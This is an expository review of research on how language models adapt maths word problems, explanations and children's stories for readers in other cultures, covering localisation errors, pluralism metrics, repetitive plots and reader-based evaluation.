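Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, give two reasons for adapting school problems. Pupils who have to puzzle out an unfamiliar setting have less attention left for the mathematics, and they may feel that the author wrote the problem for somebody else.

Suchdev and Lovato took 60 word problems written in English and had three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, rework them for pupils in other countries. Each model had to act as a primary-school teacher in a named country, translating each problem and adapting it for pupils there. The languages were Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for India; Sindhi and Urdu for Pakistan; and Sicilian and standard Italian for Italy.

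The problems contained 309 mentions of things a translator might change, such as names, foods and currencies, giving 2,163 cases across the seven languages. In each case a model could keep the item, swap it for a local one, make it vaguer, turn it into a different kind of thing or drop it. All three models took the same action in 62.5% of cases, but both the action and the resulting word or phrase matched in only 33.5%.

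This disagreement isn't necessarily bad, since Giulia, Sofia and Chiara are all good Italian replacements for Sarah. But each model drew on too small a stock of replacements. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety in bits, where losing one bit is like halving the number of equally common options. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, which is like going from 62 equally common names to 10. A pupil working through a book of these problems would keep seeing the same few names. The models adapted each problem separately, with no record of the names they had already used. Adapting the whole set in one request might restore some variety, though Suchdev and Lovato didn't test this.

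The models replaced 96% of personal names and 87% of foods with local ones, but they always kept "third-graders". Pupils in that grade are in "Class 3" in Pakistan and "terza elementare" in Italy. The models also made mistakes that a quick reader could miss. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg search competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition. In Bengali, 77 of 101 mentions of money used the Bangladeshi taka, although the pupils were in India according to the prompt. One Bengali version replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh.

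The models date from mid-2025 and the researchers used only one prompt. Neither of the two annotators knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, although colleagues helped with unclear cases. The labels cover only what the models changed, so they don't show whether a teacher would approve of the changes.

### One problem in several versions

In one of the 60 problems, the tooth fairy gives Sharon $5 for her first lost tooth, $1 for each of the next three, and $0.50 for each of the last two, for a total of $9. Claude's Sicilian version renamed the girl Carmela, changed dollars to euros, and kept the tooth fairy. The total is still 9, and the amounts are still plausible.

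Adapting the example for a class in Pakistan is harder, because a rupee is worth less than a US cent and many families there don't tell their children about the tooth fairy. Here are some changes a model might make.

| Change | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon becomes Ayesha | $9 | Works |
| Dollars become rupees, with the same numbers | 9 rupees | The sum works, but the gift is nearly worthless |
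| Every amount becomes 100 times as many rupees | 900 rupees | Works |
| Only the first amount becomes 100 times as many rupees | 504 rupees | A different problem, so the answer key is wrong |
| "For each of the next three teeth" becomes "for the next three teeth" | Unclear | The three teeth might earn 300 rupees or 100 |
| The fairy's payments become Eidi, the money that adults give children at Eid | 900 rupees | The sum works, but nobody gives Eidi for teeth |
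| An uncle gives 500 rupees of Eidi, three aunts give 100 each, and two cousins give half as much each | 900 rupees | Works for children who celebrate Eid |

The last version changes the most words but keeps the same mathematics, with one large gift, three smaller ones and two at half that size. A class in Sindh may include Hindu pupils, and birthday money would suit them too.

Models should handle units as carefully as prices. In another problem, a pool is 6 feet long, 4 feet wide and 5 feet deep, and filling it costs $0.10 per cubic foot, or $12 in total. If a model replaces feet with metres in the pool's measurements, keeping the same numbers, but leaves the price per cubic foot, the answer becomes about $424. If it also changes the price to $0.10 per cubic metre, the answer is $12 again, but the pool is now 5 metres deep.

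### Whether models can still solve the problem

The pool problem comes from *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models get worse at mathematics when the setting changes. The study adapted 1,198 English word problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. A script replaced names, foods, places and other cultural markers, but kept the numbers and left the text in English. Fourteen models attempted each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three attempts were right.

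Accuracy fell for every model in every version. The average drop ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia. The largest single drop was 6.3 points, for Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about one point at most, which could be due to chance. Mistral Saba, which had extra training data from the Middle East and South Asia, lost only 0.3 points on the Pakistani version.

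Karim and colleagues conclude that models' mathematical reasoning depends on cultural context. Some of their examples support this. In one, a model that had correctly counted the legs of dogs, cats and birds miscounted when the animals had Somali names, because it mistook "gorgor", a bird of prey, for a giraffe.

In other examples, the script had damaged the problem. One adapted problem has ". 75" instead of ".75". A Moldovan version gives the chores to Aleksandr but still calls him "her". In a Pakistani version, two people sell 64 "Sai bhaji" in boxes, although sai bhaji is a spinach dish and isn't counted in units. In another, a man's anniversary trip for his wife becomes a trip for his brother-in-law. The models then included the cost of one plane ticket instead of two, which the researchers counted as an error. But one ticket may be correct, since a man would probably join his wife on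 an anniversary trip but may well not join his brother-in-law.

So the drop reflects both unfamiliar words and badly made problems, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far better at mathematics. But the lesson about writing problems still applies. A developer can have a second model solve each adapted problem without seeing the original, then compare its answer with the original one, allowing for any deliberate change of scale. This would catch the errors in the pool and plane-ticket problems, but it would miss the problem about eggs at Eid, where the arithmetic is fine.

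### Measuring the range of views

The other task is to include several cultures' accounts of a subject, and good examples don't help with that. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well models include these accounts. With a model's help, they wrote 175 open-ended questions on ethics, religion, lifestyle, social norms, traditions, history and technology. One asks whether museums should return artefacts taken in colonial times. GPT-4o then identified the cultural references in each answer and sorted them into eight categories: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, African, Latin American, Indigenous and Others.

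The score shows how evenly the references are spread:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log n

Here pᵢ is the share of references in category i, n is the number of categories, and Σ means the sum over all categories. Categories with no references add nothing to the sum. The score is 0 when every reference is in one category and 1 when all categories have equal shares.

Suppose an answer about the artefacts has eight references, six Western, one African and one Islamic. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. With logarithms to base 2, the top of the formula is 0.31 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.06. The bottom is log 8 = 3, so the score is 0.35.

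| References in the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight Western | 0 |
| Six Western, one African, one Islamic | 0.35 |
| Two each from four categories | 0.67 |
| One from each category | 1 |

The eight models averaged 0.13. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell them to draw on many traditions, the average rose to 0.26. The researchers then built a system that scored 0.94. In this system, several copies of GPT-4o each answered from one culture's perspective, and another copy merged the answers.

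The score of 0.13 isn't a percentage, although Mushtaq and colleagues describe it as "13% culturally inclusive". A low score also doesn't always mean a Western answer, because "Others" includes references that have nothing to do with culture. A plain answer about sleep and exercise could score 0, just like one that quotes only European philosophers. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the copies' assigned cultures matched the scoring categories. The prompt for the Islamic copy included an instruction to cite the Quran and scholars such as al-Ghazali, and the scorer then counted Islamic references.

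Another approach starts from the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring an answer's coverage, which is the share of people's views that it includes, and its validity, which is the share of its views that people actually hold. Suppose interviews find five positions on returning artefacts, and an answer gives four, three of which match. Its coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and its validity is 3/4, or 75%. If the model adds four positions that nobody holds, coverage stays at 60% but validity falls to 3/8, or about 38%.

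*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It tested eight models on 60 questions, using 1,208 participants representative of the United States, and measured how many of the different viewpoints on each question the models covered. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. This is better evidence than a count of references, but it covers the views of only one country. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works up to October 2026 and found no study of the range of views that both met their criteria and compared countries or subgroups. The available measures therefore cover either many cultures or real people's views, but not yet both.

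### False balance, crowded answers and token mentions

A change that raises an explanation's score for range can make the explanation worse. The eclipse page would score better on *WorldView-Bench* if it gave Rahu as much space as the Moon's shadow, but a child might then think astronomers are undecided between the two. Neither coverage nor validity fully prevents this, because a view held by a few people counts as much as one held by nearly everyone.

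A language model explaining eclipses should give every reader the same account of what causes them. Separately, it can present the many ways people have understood eclipses as history, religion or story. On open questions, such as the return of artefacts, it can state how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

Separating the questions can also go wrong. A page on eclipses that credits Europe with the astronomy and mentions India only for the demon Rahu includes both cultures but demeans India. If the page mentions Rahu, it should also mention the Indian astronomer Aryabhata, who explained eclipses by the shadows of the Earth and Moon around the year 500.

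Including more views also makes an explanation longer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that tuning already pushes models towards longer answers, which combine information that an untuned model would spread over several answers. Wu and Bodhwani recommend merging views that differ only in wording, which saves space and stops a model from raising its score by repeating itself. Merging is hard to automate because, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains. For a short explanation, it is probably better to develop the two or three views that would most change a reader's conclusion and offer the rest on request.

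A model shouldn't leave out views to suit the reader, though. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those claims once a user had revealed a belief. A Hindu reader who asks about the artefacts should get the same main views as anyone else.

The hardest problem to measure is the token mention, where an answer names a tradition without explaining it. A single sentence that only names eight traditions could get full marks on *WorldView-Bench*. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar problem in book reviews written by models. With prompts that assigned different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers had raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' perspectives.

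The wording of the question matters when asking readers whether an answer represents them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a test in which a judging model estimates whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. This favours answers that take one side. The researchers changed the question to whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. The new question is fairer to an answer with several views, but it is easier to satisfy with a brief mention.

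A simple way to check whether a cultural reference is useful is to delete it and see what the reader loses. Most explanations would lose nothing if "Confucius also valued harmony" were cut, but cutting Aryabhata from a page on eclipses would remove a fact about who worked out their cause.

### Asking for a persona or writing in the language

The easiest way to get another culture's account of a subject from a model is to tell it to answer as someone from that culture. Another way is to have it write in that culture's language and then translate the answer. Won and Hu (2026) tested whether the two methods give the same result in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. Each model answered the questions in two ways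 for each of 12 languages other than English. It answered a translated question in that language, and the researchers translated the answer into English. It also answered in English as a "native speaker" of the language.

One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's answer in Korean suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". The Korean persona's version was harsher and warned him that "we're not solving anything".

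Across all the questions, the personas used more friendly and positive words but gave less concrete advice, less help with planning what to do, and less attention to the other person's feelings. In a separate task, the models had to choose whether to confront the other person, withdraw, or redirect the situation, for example through a compromise or a mediator.

| Choice | English | Persona in English | Written in the language |
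|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The persona answers were closer to the ordinary English answers than to the answers written in the other languages. The differences were modest, but the main pattern held when the researchers reworded the persona, kept only the closest translations, or used a second model as judge.

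No speakers of the 12 languages took part, so the study doesn't show which method comes closer to the advice a Korean friend would give. Advice in fluent Korean may still reflect an American idea of how couples should argue. The questions also came from an English-language forum and reflect whatever assumptions its users had about families and offices.

For explanations, this most clearly implies that a developer shouldn't treat a persona as an easy substitute for writing in the culture's language. It also makes the 0.94 result on *WorldView-Bench* less convincing, since that system relied on personas. Its answers for different cultures may cite different books but follow much the same reasoning as the model's default answers.

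Personas can still be useful. In Manev's experiments, asking for a group's perspective brought a model's English answers closer to those it gave in other languages, at least on factual questions. A developer who wants an Indian account of eclipses for English readers could get one draft in English using an Indian persona and another in Hindi, and compare the facts in each. Someone who knows the subject would have to check both, because a fact that appears in only one draft may have been left out of the other or made up.

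## Adapting a story's plot as well as its names and food

An explanation of eclipses has the same content whether its Moon is a cricket ball or a baseball. Stories are harder to adapt, because the plot is part of the content. Suppose a model has written a story about honesty in which Emily hits a softball through Mrs Miller's window. Her friends run away, but she knocks on the door and owns up, and Mrs Miller thanks her and gives her a cookie. A teacher in Indonesia asks for a version for her own pupils and gets this:

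> Sari was playing football when she kicked the ball through Bu Wati's window. Her friends ran away, but Sari knocked on the door and told the truth. Bu Wati thanked her for being honest and gave her a rice cake.

This is *templated localization*, which puts a culture's markers into a plot that stays the same for every culture. *Holistic localization* lets the culture shape the plot, setting, themes and values as well. A holistic version might go like this:

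> Nobody watches the snack shelf at Sari's school. You take a fried banana and put 2,000 rupiah in the tin. On Friday the tin was 30,000 short, and Bu Wati said the shelf would close unless the class made up the money. Sari had taken one banana on Tuesday and meant to pay on Wednesday. If she said so now, people might think she had eaten the other fourteen. She put her hand up anyway. By the end of the lesson eleven hands were up, and the tin was still 8,000 short.

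Indonesian officials promoted "honesty canteens" like this one in the late 2000s as a lesson against corruption, and many of the canteens lost money. The canteen changes what honesty means in the story, because Emily owes the truth to one adult, who rewards her, while Sari owes it to her whole class and gets no reward.

A quick test is to change the names and food back. If Emily could replace Sari and nothing else would need to change, the localization was templated. The test doesn't show which story is better. An Indonesian child might find the broken window natural and think a foreigner wrote the canteen story after reading about Indonesia in a newspaper.

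### When the plot should stay the same

The two terms come from *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, by Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), who accept that a template may be right when the aim is to preserve the content and make it easier to relate to. The clearest case is a lesson that must reach every class. If a railway company wants to teach children never to fetch a ball from the tracks, every version of the story needs the ball, the tracks and the adult who calls for help. Reading tests are similar. If some pupils got the window story and others got the canteen story, they would have taken different tests, and nobody could fairly compare their marks.

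Stories can teach the same lesson with different plots, though. For *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four small open models write about 13,000 short stories from 414 English and Arabic proverbs, given either in the original language or in translation. Stories written from translations mostly kept the proverb's general meaning but had different characters and events. For example, in one story written from "More haste, less speed", somebody rushes to a job interview and fails, while in the story from a translated version, a café worker succeeds by staying calm.

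These changes weren't holistic localization, however. An Arabic proverb about dogs that bark while the caravan moves on led to a story about a desert journey. Its German translation led to one about a romance writer who ignores distractions, which isn't a particularly German plot. Models also change the characters when they answer the same prompt twice. Nobody from the cultures concerned judged the results.

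### One plot for 236 countries

When a model has a free choice of plot, it may still use the same one everywhere. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini to write a "potential" American story, Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on, 50 times for each of 236 countries and territories. That gave them 11,800 stories of up to about 1,500 words. (Without the word "potential", the model had often summarised existing novels.)

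In most of the stories examined, the main character lives in or returns to a small town or village. The community is losing touch with its traditions or faces a minor threat, such as a property developer, and the main character solves the problem by bringing people together, often at a festival. There is almost no romance, and serious conflict mostly stays in the background.

| Stories for | Local details | What typically happens |
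|---|---|---|
| The United States | A small town with an old railway station; 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train" | A woman comes back from the big city, organises a community event and stays |
| Norway | Fjords, forests and a guardian spirit; 20 of the 50 titles are "The Whispering Pines" | A girl learns that her village is out of balance with nature and organises the villagers |
| Ghana (one story) | Village elders and traditional dances | The young care only about their phones until the main character holds a festival |
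| Israel | Olive trees, and friends from both communities | The friends win over hostile neighbours with a festival or a work of art |
| Palestine | Olive trees and, in some stories, army patrols | The villagers stand together and share their stories, but the wider conflict often continues |

Rettberg and Wigers point out that the Norwegian plot is nearly the opposite of Norway's best-known folktales. The hero of those tales, Askeladden (the "Ash Lad"), leaves home, beats his opponents with simple tricks, and wins a princess and half a kingdom. He never returns home to organise a festival. The Norwegian plot is closer to Hallmark's American television films, in which the heroine often returns to her home town, although those films always have a love interest.

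Rettberg and Wigers read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely, sampled others, and used word counts and similar tools for the rest, but they didn't count how many stories had this plot. They say the prompt may have caused some of the similarity. A request for "a Norwegian story" may be more likely to lead to a story about Norwegian heritage than a request for a story about two sisters in Bergen is.

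The stories also differed between countries. The American stories had no spirits, and the Israeli ones had developers where the Palestinian ones had soldiers. In some of the Indian stories the main character wants to leave the village to get an education, though in many of these she comes back. The shared plot also differs from what the survey results would predict. Models' questionnaire answers lean towards self-expression, but in these stories things turn out well for people who stay put and revive old customs.

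### Masking the names and food

Bhatt and colleagues tried to measure templated localization without reading the stories. Their method has five steps.

1. Five models write children's stories in English from a one-line prompt that gives a topic and the child's nationality. With 125 topics, 193 nationalities and five attempts at each, this makes 120,625 stories per model.
2. The researchers train a classifier, a program that reads a story and names the nationality in the prompt.
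3. They score every word by how strongly it is associated with each nationality.
4. They mask the words most associated with a story's nationality, replacing each with the same blank. They begin with the top 1% of the vocabulary and work up to 99%.
5. They give the masked stories to the same classifier, without retraining it, and see when it can no longer tell the nationalities apart.

The score in step 3 is called normalised pointwise mutual information:

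NPMI = log [P(w, c) ÷ (P(w) × P(c))] ÷ −log P(w, c)

Here P(w) is the share of all words in the stories that are the word w, P(c) is the share that come from stories for nationality c, and P(w, c) is the share that meet both conditions. The result is 0 if a word is equally common everywhere, and positive if it is more common in stories for that nationality.

Suppose the stories contain a million words, 10,000 of them in stories for Indian children. "Samosa" appears 100 times, 90 of them in the Indian stories. That is 90 times as many as expected by chance, and the score is 0.48. "Friend" appears 2,000 times, 20 of them in the Indian stories. That is the number expected by chance, so it scores 0. The researchers would mask "samosa" long before "friend".

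Here is what masking does to one sentence in two stories.

| | For an Indian child | For a Canadian child |
|---|---|---|
| Original | There lived a young boy named Arjun who loved to play cricket | There lived a young boy named Liam who loved to play hockey |
| Masked | There lived a young boy named ■ who loved to play ■ | There lived a young boy named ■ who loved to play ■ |

The sentence is invented, but its parts are typical. Bhatt and colleagues found the words "there lived a young boy named" in stories for all 193 nationalities.

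The classifier scored 0.968 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's original stories, where random guessing would score 0.005. Its score fell to the level of guessing once the researchers masked the top 11% of the vocabulary. The threshold was also 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for both Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Masking random words lowered the score much more slowly.

These percentages count different words, not running text. They don't mean that 89% of each story was the same for every child.

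### How much the masked stories have in common

A classifier could also fail because masking had turned the stories into nonsense, so Bhatt and colleagues checked whether the masked stories had become more alike. One of their measures divides the number of four-word sequences that two stories share by the number of distinct four-word sequences in both together. The sentences about Arjun and Liam have nine sequences each and share four, so they score 4/14, or 29%, before masking and 100% after.

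Whole stories on the same topic scored far lower.

| GPT-4o mini, average share of four-word sequences in common | Original | Words tied to the nationality masked | As many random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories for different nationalities | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Stories for the same nationality | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

For all five models, masking the culture-linked words made stories for different nationalities more alike, while masking random words made them less alike. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models insert cultural markers into a shared narrative template.

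The direction of the change supports them, but the overlap is tiny. If the models were filling in blanks, the masked stories should look like the masked sentences about Arjun and Liam, but about 98% of their four-word sequences differ. A low overlap doesn't show that the plots differ either. Two stories can have the same plot and share few phrases, so counting exact phrases is not a very good way to compare plots. Rettberg and Wigers's reading is better evidence about plot, even without a count.

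The classifier's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. It was trained on complete stories, where names and places make the task easy, so training did little to teach it subtler cues. A classifier trained on masked stories might have done better. Masking apparently left some differences between nationalities, since masked stories for the same nationality still had more in common than those for different nationalities.

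Besides names and food, the masked words included character traits, such as "courteous" for Japan in one model's stories and "industrious" for Kenya in another's. A story about a courteous child may have a different theme from one about a hard-working child, and the method would remove that difference as if it were a surface marker.

Finally, the study didn't compare the models with human authors, and children's stories in English tend to begin in similar ways whoever writes them. All the prompts were one line long, and none of the five models was new when the study came out. So the study shows that a fairly small part of the vocabulary accounts for most of the easily detectable difference between nationalities, but not that everything else is the same.

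Bhatt and colleagues also compared the masked words with a list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, they found stereotypes among the markers for 61 countries. For 19 of these countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes were rated offensive on average. The matches included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh.

This evidence is worrying but quite thin. Even for Australia, which had the highest rate, under 2% of the markers were on the list. Many of the country averages are exact thirds, as they would be if three people had rated a single word. The comparison also did not account for context, so "violent" could have described a storm. Checking for stereotypes properly requires looking at how they recur across many stories.

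### Naming a particular tradition

A prompt that names only a nationality is vague, and a more specific one might produce a more distinctive plot. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short pieces in three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle; the classical Tamil Sangam poems of love and war; and Bengali folk tales of village life. A program scored how similar each piece was in meaning to English translations of real works from the same tradition, where 1 means identical.

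For both models and all three traditions, the pieces were closer on average to their own tradition (0.55–0.66) than to the other two (0.41–0.56), so naming the tradition had some effect. But the models' average outputs for different traditions also resembled one another (0.52–0.66), which Rathore calls partial homogenisation. That may be right, though Rathore doesn't give the same scores for the real works, so it's hard to say how much similarity is too much.

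More surprisingly, scores for similarity to the real works fell when the requests were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, from 0.73 to 0.47 for the Rajasthani epic, from 0.62 to 0.50 for the Tamil poems and from 0.67 to 0.39 for the Bengali tales. These drops are not reliable evidence that the pieces were worse, because the scoring program was built for English text and compared the pieces with English translations. Even a perfect Bengali folk tale would probably have scored lower in Bengali than in English, a problem Rathore acknowledges.

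Repeating names also raises the scores. The prompts for the epic mentioned Pabuji or Marwar, the region where it is set, and a piece that repeats those names will look similar to the original whatever happens in it. Rathore ran no significance tests, and no readers judged the pieces, unlike in TALES, a larger study of stories about India.

### The same moral in every language

Even a story with a local plot can end with a generic lesson. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the lessons that models and people draw from the same stories. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into all 14 countries' languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals in total. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

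Readers can draw very different morals from the same story. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer and then refuses to share its food. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share.

The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer to individual people's morals than those were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also favoured widely shared values such as security and kindness, and rarely drew lessons about power or pleasure. When GPT-4o sorted the morals into ten categories of values, about 36% of people's morals fitted none of them, compared with under 3% of the models'.

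Wu and Piper collected more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human morals were written by people from the reader's own country. When choosing between two human morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own country. This is awkward for developers because a model trained on readers' choices would learn to write the generic moral.

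But culture had only a small effect on the morals people drew. Two people who read a story in the same language agreed only very slightly more than two who read it in different languages, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the variety the models lacked was between individuals. The study used just one novel per country, and it tested how models interpret stories, which may differ from how they write them.

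### Comparing models with human writers

A model that tells the same story for every country may be bad at writing about other cultures, or it may tell the same story whether or not culture is involved. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) provide the human comparison needed to distinguish these explanations. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write two stories per prompt.

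Each comparison used three stories from the same prompt. People in India and Nigeria chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to the third's. They judged 100 of these sets, and the two judgements of each set agreed 86% of the time. An automatic method, which agreed with people's judgements 82% of the time, then compared about 53,000 sets.

For most models, a candidate from the same model as the reference was the closer match 80–90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both written by people, the human candidate was the closer match only 31% of the time, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal and Hatzel attribute this to the largest models writing something close to the average human story. Human writers depart from that average in different directions, so their stories are further from each other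 than from the model's.

Different models' stories were also alike, which addresses the concern that it may be unfair to compare two stories by one model with two by different people. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from another model and a person, the human judges picked the other model's story as more similar to the reference 91% of the time.

These prompts had nothing to do with nationality, so at least part of the sameness in the other studies isn't specifically cultural. A model that writes one plot for 50 Norwegian stories would probably also write one plot for 50 stories about a haunted lift. However, the human stories were short, popular and in English. Measuring the cultural part would require comparing models' stories for different countries with stories on the same topics by writers from those countries, and nobody seems to have done this.

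### Getting a different plot

Asking a model for a different story doesn't help much. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the stories written so far and told it to make the next one as different as possible. The stories became somewhat more varied but stayed much closer to one another than to the human ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, made a clear difference only for a small OLMo model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. It had little effect on later versions of the same model, which had more training on preferences. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports better results from a method designed to vary the larger narrative decisions without lowering quality.

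Real users also write longer prompts than most researchers do. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) collected 275,635 story requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Excluding requests under 20 words, the median length was 114 words. Many users revised and resent their requests, and about 1% of these revisions concerned a character's ethnicity, nationality or cultural context.

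Prompt edits that changed or removed a character's culture were among those least associated with a change in the story's shape, meaning the rise and fall of the characters' fortunes, while edits that added or removed dialogue or details of the setting were among those most associated with one. This fits templated localization, but Deshmukh and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because programs aren't good at recognising story shapes. A user who makes the heroine Filipina and leaves the rest of the prompt alone may also want the same plot. The models were old, and more than 40% of the requests involved sexual content, fetishes or body humour, so the results provide little evidence about bedtime stories.

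Writing tools can also impose a plot. Many have the model plan a story as a series of scenes, each divided into smaller beats, as screenwriting manuals recommend. *Fabula* (2026) describes a tool built with professional writers and reports that this kind of planning kept stories coherent but introduced Western biases. The tool does not enforce a fixed plot structure. It works with character arcs, suspense and the audience's expectations instead, and its prompts leave out Western examples.

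Asking a model to let the culture shape the plot can lead to stereotyped plots. The model might give every Ethiopian story a drought and every Indian one an arranged marriage. It is probably safer to give the model a situation than a nationality, and to specify who has to make a decision, what they could lose, and whether the ending should settle it. The teacher in Indonesia is well placed to do this because she knows whether her school has a snack shelf, what a fried banana costs there, and what her pupils would think of a girl who put her hand up.

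## Having the people portrayed judge a story

The teacher in Indonesia could probably tell within a minute whether the story about the snack shelf suits her town, but a developer in another country or a program that compares word sequences couldn't. The most direct way to find out is to ask people from the place where the story is set. This takes care, because the result depends on who they are and what the developer asks them, and they often disagree.

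### Choosing the readers

Nationality alone is a weak qualification for judging a story about a particular town. Someone from Delhi may know little about weddings in Manipur. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used stricter screening to recruit more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a study of values. They asked about nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture people felt they belonged to, and accepted only people whose answers were consistent. They then selected participants in batches, giving priority to ages, genders, regions or ethnic groups that were still underrepresented.

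This screening would probably exclude many people with mixed backgrounds and many children of emigrants. If a developer expects these people to read the stories too, recruiting them as a separate group would be better. Yao and colleagues also required some familiarity with language models. That suited their purpose, but a similar rule for judging stories could exclude some of the older villagers the stories describe.

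Suitable people can be hard to recruit. The online recruitment platform Prolific had only dozens of participants in China and Singapore, so Yao and colleagues used local annotation companies. Asking a language model to answer as, say, a Tamil grandmother is an imperfect substitute. When models simulated members of the four cultures, their answers varied less than people's did and matched some subgroups much better than others. Careful recruitment of real people avoids relying on a model to speak for a group, though it doesn't settle which people may do so.

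### What to ask them to mark

Asking readers which of two stories they prefer gives little information about culture, because they may just like the smoother prose or, as in Wu and Piper's experiment, the more generic moral. Readers give more useful information when they highlight a passage, say what kind of problem it has and explain why.

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) develops a list of such problems for stories about India. The researchers showed 24 people at an Indian academic institution stories that GPT-4 had written about weddings, festivals, childhood and daily life in the participants' regions. Nine people discussed the stories in small groups, and 15 marked them individually. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories.

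| Category | What is wrong | Example from a story |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A custom, object or belief | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, an ornament for the bride and groom only |
| Unlikely scenario | The event is possible but hardly ever happens there | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | The detail is one that outsiders always mention | The smell of filter coffee wakes a South Indian household |
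| Oversimplification | A general label replaces a local one | The floor art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli" instead of alpana |
| Factual error | A fact that anyone could look up | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | Spelling, grammar or the mixing of languages | An aunt is called "Phuphaji", which means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The story contradicts itself or makes no sense | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas |

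The categories overlap. Calling an aunt "Phuphaji" is a mistake about both language and families, and noticing the problem with Father Thomas takes some knowledge of religion.

Highlighting also misses omissions, since readers can only mark what is in the text. The Sri Lankan in Qadri and colleagues' workshop who noticed that the beaches were missing would have had nothing to highlight. Readers also can't easily highlight a plot that seems foreign from beginning to end. One participant in the focus groups described this kind of problem by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India." So a developer should also ask readers what they expected to find and didn't, and whether the story as a whole seems to come from someone who knows the place.

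### What 108 readers found in 540 stories

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 people from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages. They were native speakers of the languages they judged, and the research lab AI4Bharat had already checked their language skills in interviews. After an hour of training, each person read five stories set in their own region, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages.

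Six models wrote the stories, which were supposed to be about 1,000 words long. The 12 prompts included a visit to a local market, a school project about a local hero, and a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. Readers highlighted problems, explained them, and rated each story from 1 to 5 for how relatable it was.

They marked 2,925 problems, an average of 5.42 per story or about one in every five sentences. They marked at least one problem in 88% of the stories.

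Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more problems than those in English. In nine languages with less text available for training, including Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, the number was about four times as high as in English. Most of this increase came from linguistic errors. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second.

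Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to the stories mentioning fewer cultural items, such as dishes, clothes and rituals. That may be part of the reason, but the drop in items seems too small to halve the number of inaccuracies. The median fell by only 8 items in the first group and 11 in the second, and the stories averaged about 69 items overall. Readers who had to correct the grammar in every paragraph may also have had less attention left for cultural details such as jewellery.

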